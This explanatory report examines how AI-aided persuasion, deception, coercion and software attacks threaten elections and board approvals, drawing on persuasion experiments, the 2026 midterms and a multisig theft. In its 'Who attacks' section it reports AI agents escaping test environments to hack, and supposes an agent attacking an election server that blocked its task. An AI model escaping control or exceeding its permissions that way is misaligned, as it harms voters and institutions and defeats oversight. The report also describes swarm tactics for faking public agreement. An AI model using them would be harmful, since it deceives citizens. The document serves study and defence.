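# How AI-assisted persuasion, coercion and software attacks threaten votes and institutional decisions, and what defences can do

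## How a vote becomes a binding decision, and where it can be attacked

Many decisions bind people only because some group voted for them or approved them. For example, a county's electorate chooses a sheriff, a charity's trustees agree to sell a building, or two of five signatories approve a transfer of funds. A deciding body is the set of people whose votes or approvals make such a decision binding, whether it has five members or two hundred million. Anyone who wants a different outcome can try to persuade, deceive or threaten those members, or attack the software that lists them and records and counts their choices. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes both approaches easier.

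A county election and a vote by a five-member board in charge of an organisation's money are near opposite ends of this range, but both go through the same steps. Somebody decides who may vote, the voters form a view and cast their votes, somebody counts the votes and announces the result, and at some point the result takes effect.

### A county election

Local offices run elections in the United States, and a federal agency, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), surveys those offices. Its *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026) covers 6,461 local jurisdictions with about 211 million active registered voters.

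Voting depends on the list of registered voters, which changes constantly. Between the 2022 and 2024 general elections, US election offices received 103.5 million registration transactions and removed 21.3 million voters from the rolls. An attacker who could edit the list could interfere with an election without touching a ballot. If names were deleted in neighbourhoods that favour one candidate, some of that candidate's voters would be turned away, or at least delayed by extra paperwork. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2020) describes suspicious activity in 21 states in 2016 that was later attributed to Russian hackers. Most of this activity was scanning voter registration files and public election sites for weaknesses. In a few cases intruders got into state voting-related systems, though the department knew of no altered data at the time.

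Voters then make up their minds over several months, at home and on their phones, and no official supervises or records the process. If an attacker gets a voter to switch candidates, the margin between the two moves by two votes. If the attacker keeps a voter at home, it moves by one. False information about how to vote can directly stop people from voting. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, warns in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* that there is little time to correct such falsehoods when they spread just before polling day.

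In 2024, a little over a third of US voters cast their ballots in person on election day, about as many voted in person beforehand, and some 30% voted by mail. According to the EAC's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025), over 98% of jurisdictions used equipment that marks a paper ballot or produces an auditable paper record. Only 1.2% used machines that store votes electronically with no paper record. An attacker who controlled the software of a ballot-marking device could make it print a choice the voter never made, and she might not notice if she didn't read the printout. Someone could also coerce a mail voter by standing over her while she fills in her ballot at home, which requires no software attack.

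Scanners, which 86.4% of jurisdictions use, read the ballots and produce totals. Corrupted counting software could change thousands of votes at once, but the totals reported on election night are not binding. According to the EAC's *Election Results, Canvass, and Certification* (2026), officials typically then conduct a canvass, reconciling the number of ballots with the number of voters. Most states also require an audit of the machines' count. Officials then certify the result, attesting in writing that it is true and accurate. In the 2024 survey, 40 states and territories reported an audit of the tabulation, and 17 reported a risk-limiting audit, a hand check of randomly drawn paper ballots with a preset limit on the chance that a wrong outcome goes uncorrected.

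Attackers can also target the announcement of results. An intruder who alters the totals on a county's results website changes no votes, but gives the losing side a figure to cite when the certified total turns out different. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Results* says that election-night and final totals normally differ, and that candidates commonly trade leads as more ballots come in. The county therefore already has a discrepancy to explain, and the intruder only has to add one that looks suspicious.

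*Election Infrastructure Risk*, by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, identifies attacks on state registration systems, election data preparation, state-level vote totalling and election websites as a particular risk. One of these systems can serve many polling places, which makes it a more valuable target than any one voting machine. CISA's *Election Infrastructure Cyber Risk Assessment* acknowledges that even jurisdictions with the best security practices remain potentially vulnerable to advanced nation-state attackers, and therefore ranks detection and recovery as highly as prevention.

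An election result takes effect only when somebody certifies it. The EAC's *Guide to Election Certification* (2022) lists town clerks, county auditors, canvassing boards and, in some places, a court among those who do this. WKAR's *County canvassers begin certifying vote totals after midterm elections* (2022) reports that each Michigan county has a board of two Republicans and two Democrats, with 14 days to finish. An election with tens of thousands of voters can therefore depend on a few people at the end, and an attacker who fails to change the vote can still try to influence them. *Election Certification* (2024), from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, describes two cases in which officials themselves obstructed certification. In June 2022, the county commission in Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary, citing worries about voting machines. In Arizona,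 two county supervisors unlawfully delayed certification until a judge ordered the board to finish, ruling that it had no discretion in the matter. One of the supervisors later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. Such refusals could cause delay and doubt, but the courts would not let them change the outcome.

### A five-member board

A board's list of voters is much shorter and matters more. Under the Delaware Code, which governs many American companies, a majority of all directors makes a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid meeting), and a majority of those present decides, unless the company's own rules require more. On a board of five, three directors can meet and two of them can bind the company. The bylaws may lower the quorum to a third of the seats, which here means two directors. If only two attend, both must agree. *Charity meetings*, from Britain's charity regulator, the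 Charity Commission, warns that too low a quorum may let a small minority impose its views.

People also try to exploit vacant seats. In a Delaware case, the last remaining director on a three-seat board had issued himself twenty-five million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. Neither act was valid, because one director out of three is not a quorum.

Board members form their views from papers and briefings. According to the Charity Commission's *Decision making for charity trustees*, trustees must base a decision on enough relevant information, and how much is enough depends among other things on the sums involved, the complexity and the urgency. Board members often read the same memo by the same adviser, so anyone who writes the memo or impersonates the adviser reaches every member at once. False urgency also helps an attacker, because it reduces the amount of checking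 that seems reasonable.

Casting and counting votes takes hardly any time. Directors raise their hands, or each approves a transaction with a cryptographic key and software checks whether enough keys have signed. This rule is usually called a threshold, written k of n, which means that any k of the n key holders can act together and fewer cannot. At this step, the attacker wants a signer to approve something they have misunderstood. If the organisation's system carries out approved transactions immediately, the money is gone before anyone questions the transaction.

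Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a five-person "Security Council" in which two signatures were enough to approve a transaction. Mondaq's *Drift Protocol Exploit* describes how attackers posed as a trading firm from autumn 2025, met Drift's staff at conferences, and put over $1 million of their own money into the platform. They then induced two council members to unknowingly sign transactions that handed over administrative control. The attackers used a feature of the underlying network that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, whereas ordinary ones expire after about 90 seconds. On April 1, 2026, they took about $285 million within minutes. Drift attributed the operation to a group tied to the North Korean state.

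Nothing went wrong with the counting at Drift. The rule required two signatures and the system received two genuine ones.

### Four kinds of attack

Persuasion, deception, coercion and software attacks differ in how they affect the link between a person's judgement and the outcome. The useful test is whether the vote still expresses the voter's free and informed judgement.

Persuasion changes a person's mind with arguments, facts and appeals that the person can weigh. Campaigns exist to do this. If the claims are honest, the resulting vote is still the voter's own, even if she would have voted differently without the conversation. When only one side has a far better persuader, the contest may be unfair to the other speakers, but that does not make her vote defective.

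*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines deception as aiming to make a person form a false belief. A deceived voter chooses freely but isn't properly informed. The false belief can be about who is speaking as well as about a candidate. A thousand fake neighbours posting sincere-sounding opinions mislead readers about how many people hold those opinions, even if every post is accurate. The Drift signers held a false belief about what they were signing.

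Coercion uses threats to make someone vote or approve in a given way, and vote buying uses payment. A coerced voter may be well informed, but she is not free to choose, so her ballot records what the coercer wants. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguished overt coercion from covert manipulation and classed the coercive abilities of AI systems as still largely hypothetical.

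A software attack exploits a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system is meant to prevent. It can interfere with the machines that admit voters, record their choices or add up the votes, without influencing what voters think or how they mark their ballots.

Real cases don't always fit one of these categories, and the line between persuasion and deception is the least clear. Half-truths, flattery and pressure on a frightened person fall between the two and are usually called manipulation, a term for which *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) found no consensus definition. Attackers also combine methods, as at Drift, where the thieves used malicious code to compromise devices and deception to get the signatures.

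### Why a flawless count cannot repair a manipulated vote

*Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) sets out two conditions for verifying an electronic vote. Individual verifiability means that a voter can check whether the system collected her ballot. Universal verifiability means that anyone can check "whether an outcome corresponds to votes expressed in collected ballots". Both are demanding, and a system that meets both leaves little room for secret changes to the votes. But neither condition covers the voter's reasons for marking her ballot as she did.

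Suppose candidate A would beat candidate B in a county by 50,600 votes to 49,400. On the last weekend before the election, 700 of A's supporters receive a convincing fake recording in which A withdraws from the race, and they switch to B. B now wins by 50,100 to 49,900. Scanners, a full hand count and the best cryptographic proof would all correctly show that result, because 50,100 people did mark their ballots for B.

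Officials also cannot remove the 700 ballots afterwards. They do not know what those voters would otherwise have done, and the secret ballot, which protects voters from coercion, also prevents anyone from finding their papers. A small board has the advantage that two deceived signers can come forward and say what they thought they were approving, but this helps only if the transaction has not yet gone through.

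### What AI changes

People bought votes, forged letters and tampered with counts long before AI could generate text. AI changes the cost per target, the number of targets one operator can handle at once, and the skill the operator needs.

In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation, relied on people to run its Twitter operation. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) recounts that only 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The paper attributes this partly to the limits of human labour, which is expensive and slow to produce and revise content. A language model makes it much cheaper to write a tailored message or keep up a conversation, but reaching an audience is still expensive. Sponsors spent over $187 million promoting close to 300 AI-generated advertisements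 in the 2026 US midterm elections, compared with about $50,000 on such advertisements in 2024, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures reported by CNA. Much of that money presumably bought airtime and placement.

AI may change how many targets an attacker can reach at once more than it changes the price. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared aim while varying their tone, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. One adversary could run thousands of these personas, and with enough feedback the swarm could test millions of small variations of a message and spread the ones that work. Older bots could be detected because they repeated each other, which these agents would not need to do. Schroeder and colleagues say the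 harms depend on how platforms rank and moderate content. The midterms give some reason to take that condition seriously, because three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

People with no photo-editing skill can now ask AI for a realistic picture. Toluse Olorunnipa, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026), reports that several chatbots answered researchers' test prompts with realistic images of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. AI is also making it easier to write fluently in a foreign language, research a target and do parts of the work of breaking into computers. Local knowledge is harder to automate. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), on African politics, predicts that the most plausible near-term threat will be a hybrid, in which AI supplies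 scale and people supply cultural knowledge, credibility and judgement. The Drift theft matches the human part of that description, since the thieves attended conferences in person.

These changes affect the two deciding bodies differently. An attacker targeting the county needs hundreds or thousands of voters, and so cares about cost and number. An attacker targeting the board needs two people, can spend months on each, and benefits mainly from skill.

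### Who attacks

Political campaigns want votes, mostly act in the open and often stay within the law. The campaign of Ken Paxton, a Republican candidate in Texas, released an AI-generated video showing his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won, but his party won heavily across the country, so the result is little evidence of the video's effect.

Foreign states are more patient and have less need for any particular candidate to win. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others tried to sway voters in 2026, though their efforts appeared minimal overall, and reporters found no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or altered counts. Some of the activity had other aims. A covert campaign linked to Iran published about 100 articles under invented bylines, most of them about US-Iran relations. A state that wants Americans to distrust their elections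 can also benefit when its interference is exposed. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation before the vote between the federal government and its state and industry partners, who would have to warn voters together.

Criminals want money, so they target boards, finance departments and key holders. Criminals and states can be hard to tell apart here. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, blamed North Korean hackers for the theft of $6.3 billion in October 2026, which North Korea denied. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that, according to the company, the theft involved fake job interviews, malicious downloads, compromised internal AI tools and an attack on how it authorises transactions. Binance also said it had stopped 57 other North Korean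 attempts that year.

Insiders already have the seats, passwords and signing authority that outsiders would have to steal. The Arizona supervisors and the lone Delaware director needed no AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which a few company executives or officials have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at persuasion and cyber offence. The paper's argument is explicitly about systems much more capable than those of 2025.

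Finally, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own over many steps, may attack without anyone authorising it. Political Wire quotes Olorunnipa describing swarms of agents that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks. Such an agent could attack an election office's server or a board's approval step just because it blocked the agent's task, without aiming to affect who wins. Similarly, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* concludes that nobody can rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

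### Three defences

In an independent audit, people outside the attacker's control check the announced result, and the software behind it, against evidence such as paper ballots. If power is divided into shares held by different trustees, an attacker must capture several people or organisations to use it. Under staged activation, an approved decision takes full effect only after a delay, a second approval or a limited trial, which gives people time to notice a mistake or fraud.

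## How far conversation with an AI moves voters

Researchers measure persuasion by randomly assigning people to different conversations or messages and comparing their opinions afterwards. The persuasion effect is the average change a conversation causes, compared with a control group that did not have it. Researchers report this effect in two units that are easy to confuse. In most experiments, people place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100, where a move from 100 to 98 counts as two points although it changes nobody's vote. In some, researchers also measure the percentage of people who would now vote for a particular candidate, which is closer to what decides an election.

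### Conversations about candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 2,306 Americans around the 2024 US presidential election, and with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their countries' 2025 elections. Participants wrote a few lines about the issue that mattered most to them or, for about half of the Americans, the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most. They then talked with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for one of the two main candidates. The Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with it, which took about eight minutes, and the other two experiments followed a similar procedure.

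Americans who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. In Canada and Poland the gap between the two groups was about 10 points. None of the three experiments included a neutral conversation, so these figures combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. If both chatbots had equally large effects, participants moved by an average of about 1.5 points in the United States and about five in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that the chatbots had more effect on people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate than on existing supporters.

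Lin and colleagues also asked participants whom they would vote for if the election were that day. After the conversation, Harris's share rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who talked to the chatbot supporting her, and Trump's rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the one supporting him. In Canada, the chatbot supporting the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, raised his share by 5.0 points. The chatbot supporting his Conservative rival, Pierre Poilievre, raised Poilievre's share by 7.2 points when it was free to use facts. The American chatbots also made their own candidate's supporters say they were more likely to vote, by about two points on a 0–100 scale, compared with supporters who had talked to the opposing candidate's chatbot.

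Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. A short conversation therefore seems to move voters more than an advertisement does, perhaps twice as much in a US presidential race and several times as much in Canada. But this conversation required eight minutes of reading and typing, while advertisements reach people who are barely paying attention.

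The largest effects came from a ballot question. Before Massachusetts voted on legalising psychedelic drugs in 2024, Lin and colleagues tested about 500 people and this time included a control chatbot. Strong opponents of legalisation who talked to a chatbot arguing for it ended 14.8 points more favourable than strong opponents who talked to the control. Strong supporters moved 5.6 points the other way after talking to a chatbot that argued against it. There were only 99 strong opponents, and the true effect on them could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. The effects were probably larger than in the presidential race because Americans had been arguing about Donald Trump for nine years, while few had thought much about psychedelics policy. A county sheriff's race or a local bond measure probably resembles the ballot question more than the presidential race.

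### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes conversational AI persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the average version of the chatbot moved them by 9.4 points.

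Larger models were modestly more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Among the commercial models, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Developers give these models further training, called post-training, using undisclosed methods, and differences in that training could hide the effect of size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were thought to be the same size but differed by 3.5 points. The researchers projected that a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the largest then available would gain only 3.2 points.

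The team then tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a given reply would shift the listener. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would shift the listener most. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open models, whose files anyone can download and modify. A small one, Llama 3.1-8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. The small model's result matters most for an attacker, who can get a persuasive chatbot without having access to a leading company's systems or following its rules.

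The instructions given to the model also affected how far it moved people. The researchers compared eight, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the voter's own experiences and listens without judging. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than either. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

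Personal data made much less difference. Much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to what a campaign knows about each person. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that most scholars accept that microtargeting works, while critics doubt that groups differ enough in how they respond to the same message. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party, increased their persuasive effect by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that a version without personalisation had an effect 1.6 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Voters reveal a good deal about themselves in their replies, so a purchased profile may add little.

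The evidence on whether conversation persuades better than a written message is less consistent. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that, on controversial US issues, neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues found a clear benefit from conversation. GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further. Their sample was very large, so their result is probably the better guide, but it doesn't show why conversation helps. It may help because a chatbot can answer the objection a voter has just raised, or because seven exchanges contain much more argument than 200 words.

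### AI against debaters and canvassers

A chatbot gives an attacker less of an advantage if a good canvasser is just as persuasive, because campaigns already employ human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, people in the UK rated one of ten policy positions, exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

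| Human persuaders | Effect on listeners (0–100 scale) | Lead of the AI over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research beforehand, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They were later coached in two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness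 was small enough to be due to chance. No single human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The comparison favoured the AI in one respect, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better. The experiments also did not include friends, doctors or anyone else the listener already trusted.

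In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a human canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

### Many claims, not all of them true

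The AI's advantage over skilled people seems to come from how much it can say. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait as long as a debater and write about as little, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. With these limits on the AI, participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell more than their ratings of whether they felt understood.

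That test changed speed and length together, so it can't isolate the effect of the claims. Lin and colleagues came closer by instructing some of their chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The gap between the two sides' chatbots shrank from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. It is still unclear why making many claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to the listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

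In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate, but the more persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, chatbots made 22 claims per conversation instead of the usual 6, and about 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Lin and colleagues describe a pro-Harris chatbot that told a participant Harris supported Medicare for All, a health policy she had dropped by 2024. Vargiu and Nai add that in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents.

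The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of pushing a model to make as many claims as possible. In the 2026 experiments, whether listeners thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. A campaign could therefore leave voters with false beliefs even if it deployed a chatbot with no intention of deceiving anyone.

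### From a survey to an election

The people in these experiments had signed up for a survey and gave the chatbot their attention for several minutes. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), *Nature*'s published referee reports on Lin and colleagues' paper, one referee objected that people who choose to talk to a chatbot on a survey platform may be more open to its arguments than distracted or cynical voters would be. Hackenburg and colleagues largely accept this. In 2025 they described attention as a critical bottleneck, since the long, fact-heavy conversations that work best may also be the ones people are least willing to have. Still, their participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and stayed for seven on average. In 2026 they found the AI's lead over humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, but everyone in those subgroups had volunteered,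 so the finding can't be assumed to hold for people who never would.

Voters might also resist a chatbot once they know whom it works for. Nature Asia (2025) describes Lin and colleagues' participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, but in the US experiment the researchers told people that the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards. A campaign that did the same to voters would be deceiving them. Disclosing that the speaker is an AI may not weaken its influence much, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. These experiments don't show what effect disclosing that the AI speaks for a candidate would have.

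Another referee asked whether anyone had changed sides, or whether committed voters had just conceded a point or two. The answers on vote choice suggest that roughly two in a hundred people in the United States did change sides. But these are answers to a survey question, and some of the change may come from people who would otherwise have stayed at home or chosen a minor party. The charity experiment shows that AI can also influence what people do, though only a pound was at stake. The same paper cites earlier work in which fact-heavy conversations were less effective at prompting political action than at changing opinions.

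The effect of a conversation fades over time, so less of it may remain by polling day. When Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later, about a third of the initial change in candidate preference remained, based on relating each person's later change to their earlier one. A plain comparison of the two groups gave a similar estimate, about a quarter of the original effect, but it could not be distinguished from zero. The 2025 British experiments found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their later participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

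This follow-up makes it less likely that participants were simply telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. As Hackenburg and colleagues argue, people would be unlikely to keep that up for months. The follow-up also suggests that an attacker would do better to hold the conversations late in the campaign, though nobody yet knows whether repeating them would sustain the effect.

A rough calculation shows how these limits combine. Suppose 5 million people vote and a campaign's chatbot has a proper conversation with 5% of them, or 250,000 people. If 2 in 100 switch from the other candidate, that makes 5,000, and if half of them still hold to the switch on polling day, 2,500 votes change sides. Each switch counts twice, so the margin moves by 5,000, which is 0.1% of the votes cast. In general:

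change in margin, as a share of all votes = 2 × share reached × share switched × share lasting

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lasting switches | Change in margin | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2,500 | 5,000 | 0.10% |
| 1% reached instead of 5% | 500 | 1,000 | 0.02% |
| 14% of the effect lasts instead of half | 700 | 1,400 | 0.03% |
| 6 in 100 switch instead of 2 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 0.30% |
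| A rival reaches 4% with an equally good chatbot | 500 net | 1,000 | 0.02% |

Lin and colleagues found about two switches in a hundred in the United States, and six is in the range of their Canadian results. Assuming that half the effect lasts is generous if the conversations happen months before the vote. It is more reasonable for the final weeks, because the effect on stated vote choices in the US experiment lasted better over a month than the effect on positions on the 0–100 scale.

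The 5% is close to a guess. Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour. At that rate, 14 minutes from each of 250,000 people would cost £700,000, or £280 per lasting switch, before any other expenses. The £280 figure holds only if people who accept the offer respond like members of a survey panel. A campaign would spend far less if people talked to the AI unpaid, but so far the difficulty of getting them to do so limits the attack more than any weakness in the AI's arguments.

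Smaller contests may be more exposed. In the earlier example of a county where candidate A leads by 50,600 votes to 49,400, under the original assumptions, the margin would move by only 100 votes and A would still win. But an attacker who reached a fifth of the county's voters and switched 7 in 100 of them, the upper end of the Canadian results, would move it by 1,400 and change the winner. Reaching 20,000 people in one county is easier than reaching a fifth of a nation, and voters who know little about the candidates may also be easier to persuade.

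Opposing campaigns would also cancel out some of each other's work. Each participant in Lin and colleagues' experiments heard from only one side's chatbot, whereas a voter in a real campaign hears from several conflicting sources. If both candidates reached the same number of voters with equally persuasive systems, the expected change in the margin would be zero, even if many individuals changed their minds. The danger is greatest when one side starts using these systems first or has a much better one. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even equal access would leave some power with the companies that build the models, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

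## AI-made advertising, fake participants and fake public comments

In the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people for their attention, but campaigns and foreign governments had to attract an audience themselves before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The AI material that researchers recorded before the elections was mainly advertisements, videos and posts, which people can easily ignore.

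### Advertising in the midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, kept a running count of ads made at least partly with AI. The total was close to zero in 2024 and grew quickly during 2026.

| Count in 2026 | Advertisements | Estimated spending | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | at least $19.7 million | 48% |
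| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| To 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 27% |
| Last weekend before the vote | close to 300 | over $187 million | less than half |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the October advertisements ran in 34 states. Republican campaigns and groups paid for 81% of them and accounted for 88% of the spending, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

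These sums are estimates by the tracking firm AdImpact of what sponsors spent on running the advertisements, not what campaigns paid for AI. The average in October was over $620,000 per advertisement. AI makes production cheaper. Fred Davis, who makes campaign advertisements, said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

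The count also mixes harmless uses with deceptive ones. Rogelberg notes that AI may supply anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness. One advertisement put Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, inside a Trojan horse with a banner reading "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". Nobody would mistake it for a recording. A Republican committee's video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, was more misleading because it showed him reading out his old tweets and adding comments he never made. Viewers who recognised the tweets as genuine would have had little reason to doubt the comments.

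The project's staff find these advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for generated images. They will miss advertisements that are both unlabelled and convincing, so the total is too low, as the project acknowledges. The true share with a disclaimer is therefore probably below 27%. In September, unlabelled advertisements made up 69% of those found but 78% of the spending, so viewers probably saw them even more often than the 69% suggests. Part of the recorded fall in labelling since May may be due to staff getting better at spotting unlabelled advertisements.

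### Spending, exposure and effect

Spending is a poor guide to how many people saw an advertisement. Front Line Action, a political committee, had spent only about $92,000 against El-Sayed when its fabricated scene of him laughing at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11" made international news. The coverage reached people the committee had not paid to reach. Other sponsors paid for airtime and got little attention. A Dallas programmer told NPR he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" about the AI advertisements he saw, but could not recall their content.

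It is even harder to tell whether the advertisements changed votes. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), a republished NPR report, relies on the judgement of strategists from both parties. More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Like Paxton's defeat, this is weak evidence that the advertisements failed, because the whole party did badly that year. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements, and neither KPBS nor CNA cites such a comparison.

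Some sponsors may also have wanted to mobilise supporters or raise money rather than win converts. New York University's Center for Technology Policy suggested that AI advertisements probably work better for those purposes than for changing anyone's vote, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026). If so, a video could satisfy its sponsor even if opponents find it ridiculous.

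### Foreign networks and invented agreement

In October, X said it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts in three suspected influence operations linked to Iran, Russia and China (Help Net Security, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, 2026). The accounts targeted candidates regardless of party. The number of suspended accounts doesn't measure how many real people saw the posts.

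According to CNA, Doppelgänger, a long-running operation backed by the Russian state, targeted the United States, Israel and the coming French elections at once in early October. It used more than 50 fake accounts, over 150,000 posts on X and more than 1,000 bots to boost them. This looks closer to the mass posting of earlier years than to the swarms of distinct, adaptable personas that Schroeder and colleagues warned about.

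Such a swarm would gradually create the appearance of public agreement. The operator gives each account a name, a home town and a history, and has it post about ordinary local matters for some weeks. Then a few accounts raise the chosen subject, others agree in their own words, and one or two object and then concede. This activity pushes the thread up in rankings that reward engagement. Real users then mistake the thread for their neighbours' opinion. Some who agree speak up, some who disagree keep quiet, and a councillor may treat the thread as a sign of local feeling.

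Suppose 200 residents discuss a proposal to borrow money for a school in an online thread, with 80 in favour and 120 against. If an operator adds 60 fake supporters, the proposal appears to have majority support, by 140 to 120. Sixty accounts would make no visible difference to a national argument among millions of people. Small forums are therefore easier targets, although most published monitoring concerns national politics.

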